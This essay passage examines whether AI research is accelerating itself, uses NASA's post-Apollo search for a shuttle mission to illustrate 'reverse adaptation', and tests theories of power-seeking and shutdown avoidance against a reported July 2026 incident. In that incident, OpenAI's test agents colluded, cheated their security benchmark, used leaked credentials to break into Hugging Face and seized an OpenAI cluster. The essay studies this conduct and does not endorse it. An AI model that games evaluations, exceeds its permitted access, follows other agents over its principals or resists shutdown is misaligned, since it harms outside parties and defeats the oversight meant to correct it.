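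Diminishing returns to research therefore do not rule out acceleration. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density doubled about five times for every doubling of the number of researchers, far above the threshold. Progress in chips still did not accelerate, because people did the research and denser chips did not produce more people. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work. Printing and digital networks helped speed up progress by letting more people work in parallel and reuse what others had done. AI could speed it up further, because the research would produce new researchers.

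### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level in 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent, and did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

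The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and Slack messages for July and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude models were judging how much Claude had done. Even if they judged well, the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done.

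OpenAI published different measures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced.

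Hours are an especially doubtful measure. At Anthropic, agents' working hours passed those of people in March 2026, but Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. OpenAI also reports that its researchers are each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but concedes that they also have much more computing power. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

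A problem like Ellul's polluted rivers has already appeared inside these companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote so much code that human review became the bottleneck. By August, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it. A separate system examines the records afterwards and sends roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. People have also had to spend more effort managing AI. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising it rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Agents created an oversight problem, and Anthropic used more AI to deal with it. This fits Ellul's first mechanism very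 well, but it is a burden created by automation and not evidence that progress is accelerating.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly what it would take for the loop to sustain itself. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency has added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. Those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

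Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually adds about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. Engineers' labour is also only one input to research, alongside computing power for experiments, so the figure for research effort could well be lower.

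The gap between 9 and 15 per cent offers little reassurance. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the figure would already be at the 15 per cent threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure, and research effort still tripling, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and the feedback would be strong enough. But research effort may have been growing much faster lately, which would raise the threshold. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

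METR released a more direct measurement on 5 November 2026, after working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and found that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make advances on its own. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, which is another reason to doubt that a fourfold gain for engineers meant four times the research.

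METR's index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine most of the best evidence because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

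Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace does not require feedback above the threshold. Suppose each gain leads to another half the size of the one before. The gains then add up to twice the original gain, and the pace settles at a higher level as long as people keep adding computing power at the old rate. Feedback at about half the threshold strength could therefore produce roughly what METR measured.

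The feedback may also weaken as AI finishes the easier work. If training a model depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI removes almost all of the computing needed for one of them, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples, which is most useful for the fruit within easy reach. METR tried to measure this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further one per cent improvement, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Weitzman thought this sorting through ideas would limit growth. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and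 up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions.

Ellul expected such unevenness between techniques and thought nobody could correct it, because automatism kept each one moving at its own speed. In AI research, people can affect the slower inputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also describe an opposite effect, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which companies spend on more computing power. Ellul similarly says that only a wealthy country can exploit technique fully, and that technique then repays it a hundredfold.

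### Replaceable people and unnecessary people

Ellul describes self-augmentation as a property of a whole society. Thousands of technicians each contribute a little, and factories collect improvements from workers through suggestion boxes. It hardly matters who takes the next step, because any trained person can, as physicists in several countries did with fission. But a society still has to raise and train each of these replaceable people, which takes about twenty years, and they can then refuse the work or do it slowly. Ellul's statement that technique engenders itself would be more literally true of a laboratory in which AI did all the research than it was when he wrote it, because the laboratory could add researchers as fast as it could add computers.

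A laboratory is also easier to steer than Ellul's society. Different people owned the disposal units, the sewers and the land along the river, and none of them had decided on the whole sequence. At OpenAI, managers divide up the computing power, and the company says that people still choose its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. Competition may make it hard for such people to stop, but a government or a board would at least know whom to ask.

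People would have less control if AI chose the research as well as doing it. An AI agent might then pursue its own improvement as a means to some other goal, but the feedback from AI research to better AI does not depend on this. If the returns to research were high enough, progress could accelerate by itself with systems that only did the tasks people gave them.

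## NASA after the Moon landings: an organization looking for goals to suit its means

Managers at an AI company can still decide what its research is for. Langdon Winner worries about what happens to such decisions once an organization with thousands of trained people and a great deal of equipment needs something to do. He uses the term "reverse adaptation" for the adjustment of human ends to match the available means. Winner thinks people rarely use tools in the way usually assumed, which is to start with an end, choose a tool, use it, and judge the result by that end. This is because most people take part at only one point in the sequence, as employees who run part of a system or as consumers who enjoy what it produces.

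Reverse adaptation requires more than changing a plan to fit one's resources. A family that can afford a week at the sea but not a month still wants a holiday, and will judge the week by how good a holiday it was. It would be reverse adaptation if the family took up touring because they owned a caravan that would otherwise stand idle. A rough test is whether people without the means would have had any reason to want the end.

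Some of Winner's examples are small. Speed-reading courses treat a book as information to take in quickly, although reading slowly can give people time to think. American high-school seniors spent much of their time practising for multiple-choice entrance examinations, and teachers warned the testing organization that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests left it out.

### How large systems secure themselves

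Winner's argument about large systems starts from their dependence on one another. A system with many connected parts can fail if a supplier doesn't deliver or a customer doesn't buy, so its managers plan and try to control whatever their plans depend on. The system also depends on the purposes that outsiders set for it. A purpose that made sense at the start may later keep the system from growing, and outsiders who can impose a new one at any time are as much of a risk as an unreliable supplier. The managers therefore have the same reason to control the system's purposes as to control its supply of coal or steel.

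Winner lists five ways this happens. Companies control their markets by buying suppliers, using their size to dictate prices and signing long contracts. Here Winner relies on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's accounts of General Motors and U.S. Steel. Companies also influence the politics that is supposed to regulate them, as the railroads, oil companies and utilities did. Winner finds the best examples of this among public bodies that can write their own orders, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. An organization that has achieved its original purpose looks for a new mission to match its capabilities, and Winner's main example of this is NASA.

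Companies also use advertising to create the needs they serve. Winner accepts that the desire for an automatic garage-door opener is real, but he denies that it is independent of the industry that satisfies it. He agrees that people's needs have always depended on what their society could make, but replies that no earlier society stimulated needs so deliberately. Lastly, organizations find a crisis that justifies their expansion, usually a threat or a shortage. The Department of Defense discovers a "gap" in American weaponry when interest in new projects declines. Power companies combined the last two methods in the 1970s by advertising luxury appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

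The list overlaps with the subgoals that AI theorists expect of almost any capable agent, but Winner applies it to what he calls aggregates of people and machines. He also predicts that if society considers a system important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, the purpose will get support whatever its value to society. He mentions the supersonic airliner as an example of an industry looking for a mission, but Congress had stopped funding it six years before his book appeared, which shows that such a search can fail.

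### What the cuts removed

NASA did not get most of what it wanted either. Its budget peaked in 1966 at nearly 4.4 per cent of federal spending, according to Logsdon's *Lessons from the Past* (2014), though NASA's *50 Years Ago* puts the peak a year earlier. Its share of discretionary spending outside defence, for which it competes with other civilian agencies, is a more telling measure. That share fell from 19 per cent in 1966 to just above 8 per cent in January 1969, when Richard Nixon became president, and to about 6 per cent by the middle of 1973. NASA and its contractors employed nearly 400,000 people in 1966. In January 1970 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, announced that the number would fall to 140,000 during 1971.

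The decline began before NASA reached the Moon. According to a history of engineers published by NASA, President Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him in 1965 to contain the space budget because the Vietnam War and his social programmes were already raising fears of inflation. He then put off deciding what should follow the landings.

NASA cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970 because it needed the mission's Saturn V rocket to launch Skylab, an experimental space station. That September it cancelled two more landings for lack of money. Nixon wanted to drop the last two remaining landings as well, but they flew in 1972 as Apollo 16 and 17. The Space Review notes that NASA itself endorsed cancellations as a way to save money, and Logsdon explains that the agency's leaders wanted the funds for future projects.

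The unused Saturn V rockets became museum exhibits. NASA's leaders gave up working hardware and two trips to the Moon to try to preserve an organization that could send people into space. If the available equipment alone had determined NASA's goals, the agency would have kept looking for uses for its most powerful rocket. The leaders' choice is consistent with Winner's description. He says that the argument behind all of NASA's proposals was that nobody should break up the aerospace "team".

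### The proposals of 1969

Soon after taking office, Nixon asked the Space Task Group, a committee led by Vice President Spiro Agnew, to recommend what NASA should do next. On 4 August 1969, two weeks after the first landing, NASA gave the group a plan for an expedition that would leave for Mars on 12 November 1981. The group's report in September offered three options, which would have raised NASA's annual budget from $3.7 billion to between $5.5 billion and $9.4 billion within a decade. All three included a space station and a reusable shuttle to supply it. Two put people on Mars in the 1980s, and the third left the date open. The group had also considered a cheaper plan without new human flights but dismissed it in the report as contrary to the national interest.

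The staff of the Budget Bureau, which reviewed spending for the president, described reverse adaptation without having the term. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, quotes their complaint that the main contribution they could find from manned flight was that "each manned flight paves the way for more manned flight". They thought a Mars expedition would do much more for the space programme than for the country. They also worked out that, with $1.5 billion a year, NASA would stop sending people into space in July 1970 but could still land probes on Mars and send others to all the outer planets.

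Hardly anyone in authority wanted the programme that served scientific ends at less than half the cost. Nixon said he agreed with the group in rejecting both a rush to Mars and an end to human flight. The Budget Bureau's staff had written that nobody was really prepared to stop human flight.

To fund the larger plans, Paine then asked for about $4.5 billion in October 1969 for the following fiscal year. Nixon settled on $3.7 billion in December, and Paine warned him that at this level American astronauts would stop flying in 1972, with no date for a return. Two of Nixon's staff, one of whom had worked on Apollo at the Rand Corporation, looked into the warning and concluded that NASA could manage on less than $3.7 billion. By the end of January it had $3.33 billion. This was a crisis of the kind Winner describes. He says that organizations can define a shortage as they like because outsiders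 lack the information to question it, but here Nixon's staff had enough information to do so, and the warning backfired.

NASA could not count on public support. A Gallup poll after the first landing found 53 per cent against a flight to Mars and 39 per cent for it. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human space flight and was among NASA's strongest supporters, said that Congress could vote to kill the whole programme and "you won't get one letter".

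### A shuttle without a destination

Only the shuttle survived from the 1969 proposals. According to Logsdon, the argument that prevailed came from George Low, NASA's acting head after Paine left. Low said in October 1970 that a shuttle would let the United States continue human space flight without committing itself to a major new goal. Logsdon also quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who described Apollo as going to the Moon and building whatever could get there, and the shuttle as "building a technology and going wherever it could take us".

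NASA had hoped for a fully reusable shuttle costing $10 billion to $12 billion. In May 1971 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the Budget Bureau's successor, proposed to hold NASA's total spending to $3.2 billion a year, and engineers redesigned the shuttle to cost about half as much. In December OMB asked for an even smaller shuttle, with a 30-foot cargo bay that would carry 30,000 pounds. NASA's new head, James Fletcher, insisted on a bigger one. One of his main objections was that a small shuttle couldn't carry a space station's modules or supplies.

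NASA had presented the shuttle as the way to supply a space station. The needs of the station now determined the size of the shuttle, although nobody had approved a station and President Reagan would not do so for another twelve years. On 3 January 1972 George Shultz, the director of OMB, overruled his staff and agreed to the full-size version, with a 60-foot bay, a capacity of 65,000 pounds and a development cost of $5.5 billion. Nixon announced the programme two days later. Beforehand, he agreed with Fletcher that the shuttle was a good investment, but added that the country would have to build it even if it wasn't, because space flight was here to stay.

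This fairly clearly passes the rough test for reverse adaptation, since a country that had never sent anyone into space would have had little reason to want a vehicle on these terms. NASA also planned for the shuttle to replace nearly all other American launch rockets, which would have secured it a market in much the way Winner says companies secure theirs.

Given the budget cuts, Winner's prediction holds only in a weaker form. Nixon did not support every new purpose NASA proposed regardless of its value, and he rejected Mars, the lunar base and, for the time being, the station. The president and his budget officials decided how much NASA could spend, but NASA had a great deal of influence over what it spent the money on. An organization could shrink by well over half and still keep the activity its people had built their careers around, along with its ambitions. The board that investigated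 the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, on which Logsdon sat, described NASA as "straining to do too much with too little".

### Jobs, contractors and the Cold War

Many people had ordinary reasons to want a shuttle, so it may seem unnecessary to speak of systems and their ends. William Lilly, NASA's chief budget officer, recalled that every answer to OMB had to go through him, and that his office did its studies partly to embarrass OMB's analysts. One of his opponents there was the economist William Niskanen, known for the theory that officials try to make their budgets as large as possible. NASA's conduct in these months could have illustrated that theory.

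Officials' interests did not decide everything, however. NASA's Marshall center had little experience with solid fuel and wanted a liquid-fuelled booster, which it would have developed. But by March 1972 both liquid designs were expected to exceed the $5.5 billion limit or come too close to it, so NASA chose solid boosters.

The contractors' interests explain the quarrels over the shuttle's design better than they explain the decision to build it. Low observed that the contractors' recommendations followed their vested interests. Boeing, which made the first stage of the Saturn V, recommended using a version of that stage and wanted NASA to rule out solid rockets. Lockheed, which made solid rockets, concluded that they were best. Because their interests conflicted, the contractors did not jointly demand any particular shuttle. Some people in the industry gave OMB information it could use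 against NASA, because they feared that the larger project would end in disaster for them.

Jobs mattered more to the White House. The aerospace industry was in a slump, 1972 was an election year, and Fletcher promised 8,800 direct jobs by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973. John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest advisers, later called this a very important consideration, because the jobs were in states that could decide the election. Members of Congress no doubt thought about their districts too, but the shuttle had no solid majority in the House. In April 1970 a House amendment to remove all the money for the shuttle and the space station failed on a tie, 53 to 53, with about three quarters of the members absent.

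Nixon's wish to create jobs does not explain why he created them in space. In the second half of 1971 his advisers tried to put the aerospace industry to work on problems at home. Nixon put William Magruder, who had run the supersonic airliner programme until Congress cancelled it, in charge of the effort. He had told his staff to find something good for Magruder to do. Magruder's staff considered fast trains in the Northeast, two-way television for dealing with city services, and combined power and waste systems for apartment buildings. The trains would have meant dealing with several thousand government jurisdictions and with union work rules, and the television proposal started a quarrel among broadcasters, cable companies and regulators. By Christmas the effort had nearly collapsed, and Heppenheimer says its failure made it easier to spend money on a larger shuttle.

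According to one official who attended the meetings, nobody discussed the two programmes as alternatives. But the shuttle already had laboratories, contractors, a congressional subcommittee and years of drawings behind it, and the trains had none of these. I think this is what Winner adds to the explanation based on interests. People who wanted to create jobs, win an election or keep the country in the lead all found it easiest to work through an existing organization, so they ended up supporting its goals.

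The Cold War explains Apollo better than Winner does. Kennedy ignored polls against the expense because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and support fell away as the rivalry lost its urgency and the United States won the race. This is roughly how people would treat a tool they no longer needed. But the Cold War does not explain the shuttle, since Nixon saw no compelling foreign-policy reason for an ambitious new programme. The Air Force did ask for a long cargo bay and a heavy payload. But in October 1971 David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Fletcher that he was uneasy about these requirements, and the two men agreed that the weight was somewhat arbitrary and that the length could be changed.

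### Ends that nobody chose

Winner says that people think and act throughout, and that the behaviour he describes belongs to the aggregate. He does not claim that anyone at NASA set out to replace the nation's goals with the agency's. He warns against imagining a car with nobody at the wheel, and argues that the driver is often mistaken about their relation to the car.

NASA's engineers wanted a shuttle that could do useful work. Fletcher wanted to keep astronauts flying within his budget, OMB wanted to hold down spending, and Nixon wanted jobs and national prestige without another Apollo. None of them had to believe that the purpose of space flight was more space flight, but together they acted almost as if it were. Replacing one of them might have changed little. Paine wanted to go to Mars, Low wanted a fully reusable shuttle, and Fletcher wanted whatever he could get past OMB, but each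 pressed for a shuttle while he was running NASA.

Officials' interests can also explain this, because anyone who runs NASA has a stake in its future. The two accounts then differ mainly over the remedy. If the problem is that officials seek larger budgets, a strict limit should solve it, and the $3.2 billion limit did control NASA's spending. But it did not give the shuttle a purpose. That would have required someone outside NASA to decide what the United States wanted in space, and Logsdon criticizes Nixon for approving the shuttle partly to avoid that decision.

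NASA was also less unified than Winner suggests when he writes of systems that fear extinction and set about creating new worlds to conquer. When NASA looked for new goals in 1967 and 1968, it set up twelve working groups, and the offices for science and for human flight failed to work together. Wernher von Braun, the engineer who had led the development of the Saturn V, said after the landing that too many people at NASA were waiting for another Kennedy to "come and offer us another planet". NASA may have kept flying astronauts as much out of drift and habit as from any effort to secure its future.

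Ellul's theory fits this case less well, because it requires the efficient method to win. By the Budget Bureau's calculations, the existing Titan III rocket would have been cheaper than a shuttle even at 55 flights a year, and no human mission could return as much for its cost as robots could. If people had no choice but to accept such results, as Ellul's idea of automatism holds, American astronauts would have stopped flying in 1970. Ellul might answer that NASA had its own economic study, which satisfied Shultz. But then officials had to choose which calculation to believe, and Nixon said he would have gone ahead even if the shuttle were a bad investment.

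Winner can accept this because he claims less than Ellul. Ellul holds that the ends of a whole society have withered and that technique now selects its own means everywhere. Winner says reverse adaptation is not universal, since people sometimes choose an end first and then find the means, but he expects it to become more common as large systems take over more of life. He also rejects Ellul's view that technique must end in control by one very powerful state. In the shuttle's case, one part of the government spent two years trying to make the vehicle smaller or stop it, while another part kept finding reasons to build it.

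## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026: subgoals that serve almost any goal

NASA kept looking for new missions after it had reached the Moon. Writers on AI expect similar behaviour from a single machine. It might gather money and computing power, or resist shutdown, because doing so would help with whatever goal it had. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a separate computer security exercise, and nobody had told any of them to attack another company.

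*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. Its example is a chess-playing robot that, unless designed with special care, will resist attempts to turn it off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and take resources without regard for people's safety. The goal of winning at chess is enough to lead to this behavior, because the robot can't win games while it is off and wins more of them with more computing power.

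Omohundro also expects such a system to improve itself, to protect its goals from modification, and to protect its measure of success from corruption. He defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a machine that behaves well because its designers worked hard to make it do so doesn't refute him.

Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two theses in *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so people can't rely on a very intelligent machine to be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those intermediate goals help achieve nearly all of the final goals.

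Bostrom lists five such subgoals. An agent whose only goal was to catalogue all the world's beetles would have a reason to pursue each one. It could not finish the catalogue after a shutdown (self-preservation). If someone changed its goal to butterflies, it would catalogue fewer beetles, so it would have a reason to prevent the change (goal-content integrity). It would identify beetles better if it were more intelligent (cognitive enhancement), and more microscopes and money would help it (resource acquisition). The remaining subgoal is technological perfection, by which Bostrom means finding more efficient ways to turn what the agent has into what it values. This is close to Ellul's definition of technique as all methods rationally chosen for efficiency, but Bostrom derives the pursuit of efficiency from the agent's goals.

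These subgoals don't always serve an agent's goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goals can take over. Even survival is useful to an agent only if it can do more for its goal by surviving.

### A choice between shutdown and three other outcomes

Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). To illustrate their reasoning, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose among three others. We don't know the agent's goal, so let the value it places on each outcome be an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutting down is best with probability 1/4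 and staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best with probability 99/100.

The agent in this example usually stays on, even though it places no value on survival itself, because it can reach three of the four outcomes only by staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the value an agent can expect to get from there, averaged over its possible goals. In the small case, a single outcome is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of three is worth 3/4. The probability that staying on is best is also 3/4, but power measures something else, and the two are not always equal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the first action is better for only a third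 of the possible goals. Turner calls seeking power in such a case a detour. A large airport has flights to more cities than a small one, but a traveller who can fly direct to the right city has no reason to change planes there.

The result also depends on how likely the various goals are. Suppose the value of shutdown is still a random number between 0 and 1, but the values of A, B and C are random numbers between 0 and 1/2. Half the time, shutdown is worth more than 1/2 and is the best option. The other half of the time, all four values lie in the same range, so shutdown is best in a quarter of those cases. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/2 + 1/8, or 5/8, and the agent will turn itself off more often than not.

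Turner and colleagues allow for such distributions by counting relabelled versions of them. If A, B or C has the wider range instead of shutdown, staying on is best with probability 7/8, so three of the four versions favour staying on. More generally, their theorem shows that when the agent's options have the right kind of symmetry, the relabelled versions of any distribution of goals favour keeping more outcomes open at least as often as they favour the alternative.

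The theorem is about a count of possible goals, but developers do not choose a goal at random. A company that trains a system to accept shutdown is trying to produce the one version in four that favours shutdown. Whether the count applies to real AI therefore depends on how precisely training can produce the goal developers intend.

### Objections to the theorem

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considers an agent whose desires are random, and finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. He finds that such an agent would tend to keep its present desires, to prefer options that give it more choices later, and to prefer options that leave less to chance. He doesn't find that it would generally tend to preserve itself, improve itself or gain resources.

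The tendency to avoid chance also affects the small case, which treats shutdown as one outcome. The world continues after an agent is shut down, and an agent that cares about beetles will care what happens to them. Suppose that shutdown leads with equal probability to one of two outcomes, each with its own random value between 0 and 1. An average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single one, so shutdown is now best with probability 3/16 instead of 1/4. Here Gallow's results make the agent more inclined to stay on. He can accept this, because his complaint is that the tendencies are too weak and too few to support Bostrom's later claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

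David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the usefulness of power does not by itself imply disaster. Many people would find a little more money useful for almost anything they want to do, but few of them try to take over a country to get it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek enough power to leave humanity permanently without any. In the small case, staying on is best with probability 3/4 whether or not staying on harms anyone.

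Turner himself has written that he sometimes imagines retracting the paper, because readers take it as a forecast of what training will produce. The theorem describes optimal policies, meaning behaviour that achieves a given goal as fully as possible, and training does not produce these. In Turner's later view, reward strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived, and the system need not end up pursuing reward or anything else as consistently as an optimal policy would.

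Some of these objections have answers. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many decision-makers that are far from optimal, provided that changing a few settings could redirect them towards different outcomes. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered all the goals that would have earned a system the same rewards in training, and proved under simplifying assumptions that a system with one of these goals would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training narrows the range of goals, but it may not determine what a system does in situations that never came up in training. Thorstad's objection is harder to answer with a proof, because how far an agent would go depends on what it can gain and what stands in its way.

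### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at attacking software, to decide what safeguards they needed. On 7 July its researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw.

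The fullest account of the agents' aims is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and examined the messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of their work. The records include the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

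On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Others answered, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the investigator from Redwood, reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a method of cheating that produced the correct flag for any task.

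The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Agents that had seen a flag by other means called themselves "poisoned" and expected to fail. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), everything the agents did next was "for no improvement on evaluation score".

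Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to make a fraudulent solution look legitimate. Some sought private data at Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked, and on 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined in, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. By 12 July they had administrator access to several groups of servers, and they obtained some private data.

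Early that day, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. Meanwhile, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later. It locked away the research model, delayed large training runs, and now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools.

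To find out why agents had joined the attack, METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Each agent could be assigned more than one motive.

| Motive found in an agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
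| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. It did most of its analysis with AI systems that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found that these systems tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any important removal is indicated in the text.

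### Convergent subgoals, learned habits or a badly run test

Omohundro had predicted that a machine built for a game would try to break into other machines, and these agents did so to pass a test. They sought credentials, computing resources and internet access, none of which they had been asked to get. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered whatever might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". A commenter on an essay from Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators, gives the simplest explanation, that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all become useful to a system trying very hard to complete a task.

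However, the incident can't fully confirm instrumental convergence, because the thesis is about agents with very different final goals. These agents had different programs to attack but the same kind of goal, which was to pass. Their most common aim was to learn about the scorer, which is of little use to an agent that isn't being scored. The 66 that sought infrastructure or credentials are better evidence, because almost any agent with a computer could use those.

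The agents also did the opposite of what Bostrom's list would suggest. Several gave up their own runs so that others could learn something about the scorer. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to waste it until others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational. Since it was poisoned and expected to fail, staying in operation had little value for its goal, so the theory gives it little reason to preserve itself. But the theory doesn't explain why it would help the others, unless it cared whether they passed. The wiki's exception describes a weaker AI that shares a goal with a stronger one, while these agents mostly had separate tasks.

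The agents did not protect their goals either. They adopted goals from one another, which OpenAI lists among the main causes of the incident. One agent objected that its instructions covered only the test's target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and dropped its objection. An agent with Bostrom's goal-content integrity would have been much harder to recruit.

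Training explains this sociability better. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and believes the habit spread to agents it meant to keep apart. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that unauthorized communication had increased during the run, as had attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of the available tools. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. METR did not check this explanation because it had agreed with OpenAI that the inquiry would not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent investigations of this question a few weeks earlier.

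Unlike a subgoal, a habit should persist after it stops serving the agent's goal. In the records, one agent called off a planned experiment on the scorer after estimating that it had at most a 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps a 20 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's own result. This is the kind of instrumental reasoning Omohundro describes. Other agents showed habit, joining the first team they came across without asking whether its work had anything to do with their task.

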